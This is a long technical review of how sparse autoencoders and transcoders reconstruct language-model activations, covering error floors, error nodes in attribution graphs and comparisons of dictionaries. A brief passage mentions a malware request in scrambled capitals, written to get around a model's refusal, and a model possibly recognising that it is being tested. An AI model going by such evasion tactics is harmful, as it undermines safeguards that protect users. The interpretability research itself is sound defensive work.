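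They also looked for signs of tiling in real SAEs. If thousands of latents tiled one low-dimensional manifold, many of their decoder directions would be almost parallel. In Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a near-parallel neighbour. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one examined more closely, those neighbours had died during training. Many more latents had near-parallel neighbours in an SAE for Inception-v1, an image model, though some may simply have been duplicates.

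Bhalla and colleagues report less reassuring results. They found that real SAEs mix tiling with capture, in which a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold. In this mixed state, which they call dilution, many redundant latents respond to overlapping parts of the same manifold. They reproduced this on mixtures of known manifolds in 128 dimensions with 512 latents. Capture worked best at about four active latents. With fewer, the SAE split manifolds across unrelated latents, and with many more, it diluted them. This shows that SAEs can use more latents on a manifold than they need, but not that the excess grows with width, which the pathological regime requires.

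### The shape of the activation space

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, treat all the activations at one layer as a single curved surface and focus on its intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move along the surface from a given point. Curvature measures how quickly the surface bends away from its tangent plane, the best flat approximation near that point.

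They measured both at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and compared them with the errors of 844 Gemma Scope SAEs on the residual stream. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, 16,000 and 65,000 latents for 2B and 16,000 and 128,000 for 9B. Two widths are too few to fit both a slope and a floor, so the researchers could fit a floor at only six layers, three in each model. For the others they fitted a plain power law, which underestimates the width exponent wherever there is a floor.

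At an L0 of 50, this exponent was high at the input, lowest in the middle layers and highest about five-sixths of the way through the network. The peak was within about 0.03 of 0.181, the exponent the joint law gives for GPT-4 at the same relative depth and sparsity. The match is only rough, because the GPT-4 value comes from a fit that includes an error floor.

Curvature alone accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the exponent between layers of the 2B model and 93 percent in the 9B model. Intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 88 and 81 percent. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the exponent and the geometry both change smoothly with depth, and two smooth curves can easily correlate. To address this, Zaher and colleagues held out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their exponents from the rest. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together explained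 83 percent of the variance for the 2B model and 96 percent for the 9B model. For the 2B model, the best formula based on depth alone did worse than predicting the average, and for the 9B model it explained 18 percent. This is a fairly weak comparison, because polynomials in depth extrapolate badly. After the researchers removed a flexible depth curve from the exponents, geometry couldn't predict the small variation that remained.

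The six layers with a fitted floor help explain why curvature predicts the exponent so well. In the 2B model, the exponent fitted without a floor fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature increased, but the exponent fitted with a floor stayed between 0.38 and 0.40. The layers therefore seem to differ mainly in their floors. Within each model, layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension also had a higher floor. Three layers can be ranked in six ways, so the rankings would match in both models by chance about 1 time in 36.

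#### Synthetic surfaces

Curvature and intrinsic dimension rise and fall together in the Gemma models, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces on which they could vary the two separately. Each one is the set of points

$$x(z) = Uz + \frac{a}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\cos(w_j^{\top}z+\phi_j),$$

where $z$ ranges over a cube with $d$ dimensions. The first term places the cube flat in a 128-dimensional space, and the second bends it in $m = 256$ random directions. Intrinsic dimension is $d$, between 4 and 16, and the amplitude $a$ controls the curvature. Thirteen surfaces were exactly flat. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with *k* = 32 and five widths from 256 to 4,096 latents, using the same convergence rule for all of them.

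For the 113 curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the shares of variance explained were as follows:

| Predictor | Rate at which error falls with width | Error at 4,096 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension alone | 82% | 23% |
| Curvature alone | 9% | 51% |
| Both | 90% | 76% |

Intrinsic dimension mostly determined how quickly the error fell as width increased, while curvature better predicted how much error remained. On the flat surfaces, the remaining error was below 0.002 percent.

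A few latents can span the tangent plane at a point, but a curved surface departs from that plane by an amount proportional to its curvature times the squared distance from the point. A *d*-dimensional surface can bend into as many as $d(d+1)/2$ further directions, so a dictionary needs up to $d + d(d+1)/2$ active latents to cover both the plane and these directions. The total is 27 for six dimensions and 35 for seven, so the analysis with *k* = 32 leaves out surfaces with six or fewer dimensions.

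An appendix to the paper argues that at low *k* this leftover error would persist even with unlimited latents. That seems too strong, because more latents would let each group cover a smaller patch of the surface, which reduces the error. By a standard covering argument, the width of a patch falls as $n^{-1/d}$, so the squared error of a tangent-plane approximation falls as $n^{-4/d}$. For a 20-dimensional surface, a dictionary ten times as wide would remove about 37 percent of this error. Curvature would therefore make the error fall slowly, in a way that resembles a floor over a limited range of widths. The paper's conclusion makes a weaker claim than the appendix, that extra width reduces the error slowly over the widths that researchers can train.

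Training length is another reason to be wary of the fitted floors in Gemma. Google trained the SAEs with 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens and those with 1 million on 16 billion, but by Gao and colleagues' rule, the widest ones needed about 60 billion. Undertraining raises error most in the widest SAEs, which flattens the curve and can make a floor appear where there is none. Zaher and colleagues removed 19 of 212 data points that were inconsistent with their scaling law, most of them from the two largest widths, but this doesn't correct the remaining points. The synthetic experiment avoids this problem, but each of its SAEs has only one surface to learn, whereas real activations combine many features.

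### Noise and interference

Gao and colleagues suspected that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, including, in the extreme case, Gaussian noise. Zaher and colleagues report that Gao's group tested this by training SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise. The width exponent was 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of similar dimensionality.

If both power laws held over a thousandfold increase in width, the error would fall by 83 percent on the GPT-2 activations but only by 24 percent on the noise. If each kind of component contributed half of a narrow dictionary's error, noise would account for more than four fifths of the error remaining after the same increase. A fitted curve would show an almost constant remainder, even though neither component has a true floor.

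Noise also fits the geometric account. It has no curvature, but it fills every available dimension, so it has the highest possible intrinsic dimension and extra dictionary width reduces the error very little. Zaher and colleagues therefore treat the noise hypothesis as an extreme case of the effect of intrinsic dimension, and present curvature as an additional cause.

Overlap between features can produce something like noise even if the activations contain only true features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) shows that a dictionary whose directions match the true features exactly can still leave an error. When one feature is active, latents with overlapping directions may fire too, and the decoder adds their directions to the reconstruction. A high threshold would prevent this when a feature fires alone, but overlaps add up when many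 features fire together. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds in theory that SAEs recover heavily overlapping features at reduced strength and lose some altogether.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide a large artificial dataset for studying such effects. It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. If their directions were random, the combined interference on any one feature would be about a fifth of a typical feature's strength. They estimate that a billion features would overlap to a similar degree in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. As with real features, some are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and some are subtypes of others, as "golden retriever" is of "dog".

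Because the true features are known, these tests can show that a lower error often doesn't mean an SAE has learned more of them. Matching-pursuit SAEs choose their active latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed the data well but matched the true features poorly, because they used the interference to lower the error. Matryoshka SAEs, which also have to reconstruct the input from smaller subsets of their latents, matched the true features best despite relatively poor reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of true features, so the standard benchmark doesn't show whether interference would leave an error floor in a dictionary with enough latents for all the true features.

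### Observations that would separate the explanations

The error curve alone probably can't settle the question. Zaher and colleagues compared a power law with a floor against alternatives, including a sum of two power laws, and the version with a floor fitted best at five of the six layers. But this test used at most seven widths per layer, and the widest SAEs were undertrained. The explanations differ more clearly in what the additional latents would do and what else would lower the error:

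| Main cause | Additional latents in a wider dictionary | Most effective way to lower the error |
|---|---|---|
| Rare features | Respond to new, rarer concepts | More width and training data |
| Feature manifolds | Crowd around concepts the dictionary already has | Training that discourages tiling |
| Curvature | Cover smaller patches of the activation space | More active latents |
| Noise | Show no consistent pattern | Many more active latents, with little gain in interpretability |

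A good test of the rare-feature explanation would be to pick a rare concept and measure the error on texts about it as the dictionary grows. The error should drop sharply once the dictionary has a latent for the concept if a missing feature is the cause, but gradually if the cause is curvature or noise. The medical SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues offer some support for the rare-feature explanation, but a narrower range of text could also reduce the dimension and curvature of the activations.

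To test for manifold tiling, one could train a narrow and a wide SAE to convergence on the same activations and examine the latents that only the wide one has. Near-parallel directions that respond to different values of the same property would suggest tiling. The nearest-neighbour measurements on Gemma Scope are already evidence against large-scale tiling, at least at the widths that Michaud and colleagues examined.

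If curvature is the main cause of the floor, the floor should fall markedly once *k* is large enough to cover the directions in which the surface bends. The six Gemma layers have intrinsic dimensions of roughly 15 to 26, which puts that point between 135 and 377 active latents. In the joint law for GPT-4, the floor falls by only about 6 percent with each doubling of *k* between 32 and 512. This is only weak evidence against curvature as the main cause in GPT-4. Nobody has published the intrinsic dimension of GPT-4's activations, and the law uses a smooth power of *k*, so it couldn't show a sudden drop even if there were one.

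To test whether the residual error is noise, one could train a second SAE on it and another on Gaussian noise with the same covariance. If the two did equally well, there would be little reason to think the error contained sparse features. Engels and colleagues trained an SAE on the nonlinear error, and it explained far more of the error than it could have if the error were noise spread evenly over thousands of dimensions. But noise concentrated in fewer directions might give a similar result, and they don't report a comparison with Gaussian noise of the same covariance.

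The causes may also act together, and a synthetic test would then help to calibrate these measurements. SynthSAEBench lets users change any part of its data model and can handle hundreds of thousands of features. Researchers could add curved manifolds and dense noise in known amounts and check which of the tests above recovers the correct mixture. All of these experiments on trained language models used SAEs, so the next step could be to repeat the tests on transcoders.

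## Error nodes measured in attribution graphs

Most of the evidence so far comes from SAEs at a single layer. Attribution graphs use transcoders at every layer, and Ameisen and colleagues used these graphs' scores to compare dictionaries of different widths and designs.

### Scores for the 18-layer model

They scored graphs for their 18-layer research model on 260 prompts from the Pile, a public text collection, with its books removed. A typical prompt is a fragment of a patent ending in "the optical fiber 104 is optically", where the next word is "coupled". They kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. For each prompt they built graphs from CLTs, from per-layer transcoders and from the model's own MLP neurons, with weakly active neurons set to zero.

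The CLTs had between 300,000 and 10 million features in total. Average scores improved with width, with what Ameisen and colleagues call "large but diminishing returns", but switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved them more than any increase in width did. These averages appear only in a plot, so there is no width exponent for the error-node share to compare with the exponents for reconstruction error. The wider CLTs also trained for more steps, so their better scores aren't purely an effect of width.

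Ameisen and colleagues give exact scores for one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". They also give average path lengths from the input tokens to the output, but link those to a graph for another prompt, the Copenhagen analogy. Both dictionaries have 10 million features across all layers.

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement score | Error-node share | Average path length |
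|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% | 2.3 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% | 3.7 |

Even with one of the better dictionaries trained so far, and on a fairly small model, about two fifths of the influence on this output comes from error nodes. With per-layer transcoders, the share is nearly two thirds.

Without the error terms, the largest CLT matched the model's most likely next token only 50 percent of the time. The match rate is probably higher on ordinary text, because the filter on prompts removes tokens that the model is nearly certain of, which even an imprecise replacement model would usually get right. Many of the remaining tokens are ones where a small error could change the top prediction.

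### How errors compound along a path

The two dictionaries have almost the same completeness, so their replacement scores differ mainly because the per-layer graph has longer paths.

A rough model shows the size of this effect. Suppose that every step back from the output avoids error nodes with the same probability, equal to the completeness score $C$, and that a path has $L$ steps. The replacement score $R$ is then about

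$$R \approx C^{L}.$$

For the CLT this gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$, compared with a reported score of 0.61. For the per-layer transcoders it gives $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, compared with 0.37. These are rough estimates, not calculations from *Circuit Tracing*, and the close match is partly luck, since the scores and path lengths may come from different prompts.

Under the same model, the CLT's shorter paths account for more than four fifths of its advantage in replacement score. If the per-layer transcoders kept their completeness of 0.78 but had paths of 2.3 steps, their score would rise from 0.40 to 0.56. The CLT's higher completeness accounts for the remaining 0.04.

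One weakness of the model is that the reported path lengths cover only paths that reach an input token. Long paths are more likely to hit an error node first, so the average leaves many of them out. An exact relation avoids this problem. Let $N$ be the average number of steps in a backward walk from the output, including walks that end at an error node. If completeness is an average over the output and the features, then for any single graph

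$$1-R = N\,(1-C).$$

The left side is the probability that a walk ends at an error node. The right side is the number of steps multiplied by the average chance that a step lands on one. The scores in the table imply an $N$ of about 1.95 for the CLT and 2.9 for the per-layer transcoders. Both values are below the reported path lengths, as expected, because error nodes end some walks early.

#### Why per-layer paths are longer

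This is partly because the residual stream of many models, including the 18-layer one, grows in length from layer to layer. Each layer divides its input by that length, so information from early layers fades unless later layers write it again. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for every repetition, as with the seven consecutive Copenhagen features, and each feature adds a step to the path.

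Long chains are also easily broken. If the dictionary lacks a feature for one link, an error node takes its place and the trace stops there, even if every other link has a feature. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking".

However, some of the CLT's advantage may come from leaving out steps that the subject model takes. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other through the layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange. If it also happens in the subject model, the CLT scores better even though it describes the model less accurately.

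#### Whether the comparison is fair

Comparing dictionaries with the same number of features favours the CLT because its decoder is larger. For the 18-layer model, a CLT has about five times as many parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues say that at equal training cost, CLTs still did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others.

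In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published a joint review of circuit tracing that included a better-matched comparison. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained many kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 131,072 features per layer for the per-layer transcoders and 32,768 for the CLTs to keep the number of parameters roughly equal. The CLTs generally still had higher replacement scores at a given L0, both on GPT-2 small and on Llama 3.2 1B. But the review describes the per-layer transcoders as "not dramatically worse", which is a much smaller gap than the one between 0.61 and 0.37.

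GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, so long chains have less room to form. If the compounding argument is right, the advantage of CLTs should grow as the subject model gets deeper. Nobody seems to have tested this on models that differ only in depth.

### Prompts that the average hides

An average over ordinary text is a poor guide to the prompts on which a graph fails. On the malware request with scrambled capitals, for example, almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, which hid the source of Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal. Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the prompt looks very different from the CLT's training text.

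This failure is awkward for safety work because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts on purpose. Error nodes may therefore dominate in the cases an investigator most wants to trace. Training a wider dictionary on the same ordinary text might not help much.

Completeness can make such a graph look better than it is. Suppose the output gets all its input from a refusal feature, the refusal feature gets all its input from a second feature on the same token, and the second feature gets all its input from error nodes. Two of these three nodes, the output and the refusal feature, are fully explained, so completeness is 0.67. The replacement score is zero, because no path leads back to the prompt.

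Completeness scores vary even among ordinary prompts. The graph for the patent sentence scores 0.80, while the same model's graph for an acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", scores 0.87 even after light pruning. This 0.07 difference is more than three times the difference between the CLT and the per-layer transcoders on the patent sentence. A single example is therefore a poor guide to a dictionary's quality, and this also applies to the scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

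A missing feature can also make it look as though the model skipped a step. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the 30-million-feature CLT to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In only about half of the poems they examined, they found features for the planned rhyme word that were active before the model began the line. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the CLT may have had no feature for the planned word. Researchers can't tell which from the graph alone, because a plan without a feature would be inside an error node.

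### What pruning adds

The scores above for the 260 prompts describe complete graphs, which are too large to read because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the most influential ones until these account for a set share of the total influence, 80 percent by default. They then prune the edges in a similar way, keeping enough to account for 98 percent of the influence. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

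Since deleted nodes count as error, completeness falls as the graph shrinks. On the acronym prompt, the trade-off was as follows:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, the average node in the graph lacks 30 percent of its input. With paths of 2.3 steps, the rough model would give a replacement score of about 0.44, so more than half of the influence on the output would come from error nodes or features removed by pruning. Unlike the residual error, the removed features are still available and can be put back, but interpreting only the pruned graph leaves them unexplained.

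The diagrams in published case studies are even smaller than pruned graphs. Researchers select the interesting parts of a pruned graph, group similar features and draw the result as a few boxes. Ameisen and colleagues didn't score these diagrams because the diagrams omit features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one for "this is a math problem" on an addition prompt. The share of the output a diagram explains is therefore unknown, though it must be lower than the pruned graph's.

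Pruning rules differ, which makes scores for pruned graphs hard to compare. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps 80 percent of the node influence and 95 percent of the edge influence, and Hanna and colleagues use the same settings in their example code. Lindsey and colleagues add the contribution of each removed feature to the error node at the same layer and position before they take absolute values. If the feature's contribution and the error's have opposite signs, they partly cancel, and the graph scores better than it would if their absolute values were added separately.

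Pruning also affects how sparse a dictionary should be. Lindsey and colleagues compared dictionaries with different L0 values after pruning their graphs to the same size. The best results came from dictionaries with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph was meant to contain. Sparse dictionaries without pruning did worse, as did very dense dictionaries with heavy pruning. A researcher who wants a small graph is thus better off training with a higher L0, which also lowers the reconstruction error, and then removing the less important features on each prompt.

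### Scores from open replications

The best scores so far come from small open models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for training CLTs and tests it on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. It reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for both models. That replacement score would put the error-node share at about 20 percent, half of what Ameisen and colleagues found on the patent sentence.

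Their CLTs have half the error-node share of Anthropic's CLT on the 18-layer model, which looks like a clear improvement, but their reconstruction error is roughly twice as high. They explain 70 to 80 percent of the variance, which leaves an error of 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 11.5 percent for Anthropic's CLT. Differences in the subject models, the prompts or the scoring must explain at least part of the lower error-node share.

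The graphs themselves should be comparable. Draye and colleagues compute them with circuit-tracer, a library by Hanna and colleagues that implements the method from *Circuit Tracing*. Two of that paper's lead authors also co-wrote the library. By default, the library traces back from the most likely next tokens, taking enough to cover 95 percent of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. A graph's score is an average over these tokens, so it can differ from the score for the correct token alone.

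The prompts are a more likely source of the difference. The evaluation in *CLT-Forge* does not specify the prompts behind its scores or the pruning settings. Its one graph is for GPT-2 on the sentence 'The opposite of "large" is' and has a replacement score of 0.77. Ameisen and colleagues used very similar prompts, about the opposites of "hot" and "small", to develop their method, but did not include them in their 260 evaluation prompts. A short sentence with a familiar pattern is probably easier to trace than a passage from a patent.

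Draye and colleagues also say they obtained their scores at "low sparsity levels", which could mean few active features or many. If it means many, the high L0 would raise the replacement score on its own.

The exact relation between the two scores also suggests that completeness in particular may not mean the same thing in the two papers. A replacement score of 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95 imply walks of about four steps, twice as long as those in Anthropic's CLT graph, although GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B have fewer layers than Anthropic's model. If the code also counts tokens and error nodes as fully explained nodes, the same scores imply three steps. Both scores are rounded, so this is only a rough check.

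GPT-2 also does well with simpler dictionaries. In one experiment, Lindsey and colleagues used per-layer transcoders with an added linear connection from the MLP's input to its output, and got a replacement score of 0.72 and a reconstruction error of 22.6 percent. The review scores its GPT-2 dictionaries on 260 prompts, the same number Anthropic used. It adds an end-of-text marker before each prompt and leaves that marker out of the graph, because GPT-2's activations on the first token are abnormally large.

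#### What the scores imply about model size

These results don't show whether the error-node share grows with the size of the subject model. The open models are small, the size of the 18-layer model isn't public, and each group used different prompts. *CLT-Forge* gives a single approximate score for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B together, even though Llama has about ten times as many parameters. *Circuit Tracing* gives the reconstruction error and L0 for Claude 3.5 Haiku but no average replacement score.

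The rough model gives some idea of what to expect for Haiku. Relative to the variation in the MLP outputs, the typical error vector was about 1.4 times as long in Haiku as in the 18-layer model. If the input from error nodes grows in proportion to this length and nothing else changes, completeness falls from 0.80 to about 0.74. The replacement score falls from 0.60 to about 0.51 with paths of 2.3 steps, or to 0.41 with three steps, which might be more realistic for a deeper model.

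This estimate could be too high or too low. Haiku's CLT has more active features, so influence has more paths that bypass the error nodes, but the errors might line up more closely with directions that later features respond to. Averages for Haiku on the same 260 passages would be far more informative than a calculation like this, though the filter for correct but uncertain predictions would select different tokens for a more capable model.

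### How much error is acceptable

There is no agreed threshold for how much influence from error nodes is too much. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to compare training methods and to flag prompts on which the graphs are poor, not as targets in their own right. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when a large proportion of its influence comes from error nodes, but they don't say how large. Lindsey and colleagues write that in many cases error nodes are "simply too prevalent" to trace the important circuits, but they don't give a number either.

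In their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is the closest thing to a success rate, but they stress that the rate is hard to quantify, that the published examples are selected successes, and that even those show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Reconstruction error doesn't account for all of the other three quarters, because frozen attention causes some failures that no dictionary for MLPs could prevent. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, for example, Haiku's graph showed that the model answered "B" because of features on the tokens after the correct option, but not how it had recognised that option as correct. The study doesn't break down failures by cause or report scores for the successful graphs, so readers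 can't tell what replacement score would have been high enough.

How much error is acceptable also depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. To show that a mechanism exists, a researcher only needs to find one path through interpretable features and confirm it by experiment. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activates features for Texas before answering "Austin". Hanna and colleagues found the same intermediate step in Gemma 2 2B, using a CLT with 2.5 million features. These results hold even if much of each graph is error. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used a CLT on GPT-2 and found features that help the model complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year.

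A claim that something is absent requires much more. Suppose an auditor wants to show that a model's answer did not depend on recognising that it was being tested. If 40 percent of the influence comes from error nodes, they could easily contain that recognition. Even 5 percent might be too much, because a single feature can change an answer with only a small part of the total influence.

Under the rough model, such a standard would be demanding. With paths of 2.3 steps, cutting the error-node share to 10 percent requires a completeness of about 0.955, which means the share of a typical node's input that comes from error nodes would have to fall from 20 percent to 4.5 percent. With the 3.7 steps of the per-layer graph, it would have to fall to 2.8 percent.

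## Whether lower reconstruction error makes a better replacement

Widening a dictionary can shrink the error nodes in an attribution graph without making the dictionary a better replacement. It may match an MLP's outputs closely but compute them differently, or use its width to capture details that hardly affect the subject model's predictions. Reconstruction error can't detect either problem, so researchers have also checked how well the model predicts text with the replacement in place, and whether a change in input changes the replacement's output as it would the original's.

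### Sparse neurons against transcoders

The simplest alternative to a transcoder is the MLP itself with most of its neurons switched off. Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron below a threshold to zero, and the resulting MLP did much worse than transcoders on all their measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski revisited the comparison in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) and got a more mixed result.

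They first had to decide what counts as one unit. Most recent open models use gated MLPs, where the activation of neuron $i$ is a product of two readings of the input:

$$a_i = \phi(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = \mathbf{w}_i^{\text{gate}}\cdot\mathbf{x}, \qquad u_i = \mathbf{w}_i^{\text{up}}\cdot\mathbf{x}.$$

$\phi(g_i)$ is close to zero when $g_i$ is negative and close to $g_i$ when $g_i$ is large and positive. A strong activation therefore usually needs a positive $g_i$, but $u_i$ can have either sign. A strongly positive neuron responds roughly to the direction $\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{up}}+\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{gate}}$, and a strongly negative one to $\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{up}}-\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{gate}}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski count the positive and negative cases as separate units, so the 10,240 neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B give 20,480 units. At each token they keep the *k* most active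 units, with *k* between 32 and 128.

Without any training, these sparse neurons are a poor replacement. On Gemma 3 4B their reconstruction error is above 1, which is worse than always returning the mean output. The likely cause is an extra normalisation step that this model applies after each MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore added a linear correction,

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W\mathbf{y}_k + \mathbf{b},$$

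where $\mathbf{y}_k$ is the output of the *k* active units and $W$ is a single 2,560-by-2,560 matrix for each layer. They trained the corrections on about 160 million tokens to reduce both the reconstruction error and the KL divergence between the replacement model's predictions and the original's.

With the correction, sparse neurons still had substantially higher reconstruction error than transcoders but lower KL divergence. The pattern held in other models. The results appear in plots without exact values, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

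The comparison also favours the neurons because their correction was trained partly on KL divergence, whereas transcoders are normally trained only to reconstruct MLP outputs. Some of the neurons' advantage may come from this training signal. Giving the transcoders the same correction would show how much.

Comparing the neuron replacements with each other avoids this problem, because they all had the same training objective. Shabalin and Piotrowski added a linear map from the MLP's input, and then an extra learned vector for each neuron. Both additions lowered the reconstruction error, but neither improved the KL divergence. So at least some reconstruction error makes no difference to the model's predictions. The paper is inconsistent about how far the error fell. In the main text, the additions close some of the gap to transcoders, but in an appendix, the linear map alone brings the error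 below the transcoders' error.

In attribution graphs for 30 prompts, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders had higher replacement scores than sparse neurons at an L0 of 10 to 100 per layer, but the TopK transcoders did not. For sparse neurons, the error nodes contain the neurons left out, and the score reaches 1 if every neuron is kept. So a replacement that predicts better when it runs on its own can still leave a larger share of the graph to error nodes.

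### Neuron features

Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that graphs made from neurons and from transcoders often had nearly the same nodes. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both have cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. These features are a minority of the dictionary, but they fire more than ten times as often as the others. In the later layers of many open transcoders, they account for about half of all feature activations.

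Their share of the dictionary also rises with the size of the subject model. The Gemma Scope 2 transcoders show this well because they all have 262,144 features per layer and a similar L0, from 41 to 47. The table gives the share of neuron features in the second half of each model's layers. It also gives the error-node share, calculated from the median replacement score on up to 200 prompts per model.

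| Subject model | Layers | Signed neurons, as a share of dictionary width | Neuron features, as a share of the dictionary | Error-node share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 5.3% | 3.6% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 7.8% | 7.2% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 11.7% | 10.7% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 16.4% | 17.7% | 51% |

The third and fourth columns nearly match, which supports the explanation in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that larger models have more neurons to copy while the dictionary stays the same size. But this can't be the whole explanation. Two thirds of the way through the 27B model, 97,000 features pass the looser threshold of 0.6, more than twice the number of signed neurons, so many neurons there must have several copies.

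The last column is more important for circuit tracing. It gives a like-for-like comparison that wasn't possible with Anthropic's graphs. With width fixed, the error-node share grows with model size, but only by 13 percentage points over a 27-fold range of parameters, with almost none of the increase between 12B and 27B. In the Qwen3 family, the share rises from 51 percent for the 8B model to 60 percent for the 14B model, again at the same width, even though the larger model's transcoders have more active features.

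Worse reconstruction may not be the only cause of the lower replacement scores. Per-layer transcoders form longer chains in deeper models, and longer chains lower the score on their own. The prompts also differed, because the filter for correct but uncertain predictions selected harder prompts for more capable models.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small MLPs, have far more neurons. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 per layer, so a transcoder with 262,144 features has only about one feature for each signed neuron. A transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on one layer of this model had features for only a quarter of that layer's neurons. They advise against transcoders with fewer than four features per MLP neuron, because these may do little more than copy neurons imperfectly. They think this rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models in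 practice.

### What the extra features contain

If the most active features are copies of neurons, it is unclear what a wider dictionary adds. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders with *k* = 64 and five widths on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. At each width they trained a second transcoder from a different random start and looked for features that appeared in both, since a feature that reflects something real in the model should reappear.

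| Features | Neurons with a matching feature | Features found in both runs | Share of activations from features found in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 78% | 9,800 | 30% |
| 65,000 | 87% | 13,000 | 25% |
| 128,000 | 90% | 16,500 | 22% |
| 256,000 | 93% | 20,400 | 20% |
| 1 million | 93% | 22,000 | 14% |

Coverage of the neurons levels off at 256,000 features. The widest dictionary has about 32 times as many features as the narrowest, but only 2.2 times as many of its features reappear in the second run. At most widths, more than half of the reappearing features are neuron features.

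This result counts against wider dictionaries, but they may not have been trained for long enough. All of the TopK transcoders trained for 15,000 steps, or about 490 million tokens. By the rule Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, a dictionary 32 times as wide needs about ten times as many tokens. At a width of 262,144, the encoder directions of features other than neuron features still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their random starting points, which suggests that training was too short. The median for neuron features was almost zero, and unrelated directions in 2,560 dimensions usually have a similarity of about 0.02.

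The result also depends on the type of transcoder. At the same width, a JumpReLU transcoder had 67,000 features that reappeared, compared with 21,000 for TopK. Only 13,000 of the JumpReLU transcoder's features were neuron features, so most of those that reappeared were not copies of neurons. This exception matters because Anthropic's CLTs and Gemma Scope 2 both use JumpReLU. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what the other reappearing features are.

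A feature may be meaningful even if it doesn't reappear in another dictionary. Two dictionaries can use different directions to describe the same feature manifold well, even if none of their features closely match.

#### Matching the output without matching the response

The MLP's Jacobian, which describes how its output responds to small input changes, provides a second line of evidence. An attribution graph traces influence through each feature's encoder and decoder directions, so a transcoder whose Jacobian differs from the MLP's will give misleading paths even if its output matches. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the two Jacobians. Neuron features alone also gave about 0.3, while all the other features together gave about 0.05. In late layers, sparse neurons at the same L0 had a cosine similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher than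 the full transcoder's.

The features that aren't copies of neurons therefore lower the reconstruction error but do little to reproduce the MLP's response to small changes. They could still be useful for larger changes, which this test doesn't cover.

A simpler experiment also shows that a replacement can have fairly low error without producing its outputs the way the original does. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained ordinary MLPs to imitate an MLP from Gemma 3 4B. A copy with the original width had an error of 2.3 percent, and 73 percent of the original's neurons had a close match in it. A copy one eighth as wide had an error of 15 percent, which is lower than that of many transcoders, but less than 1 percent of the original's neurons had a close match in it.

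### Responses to perturbations

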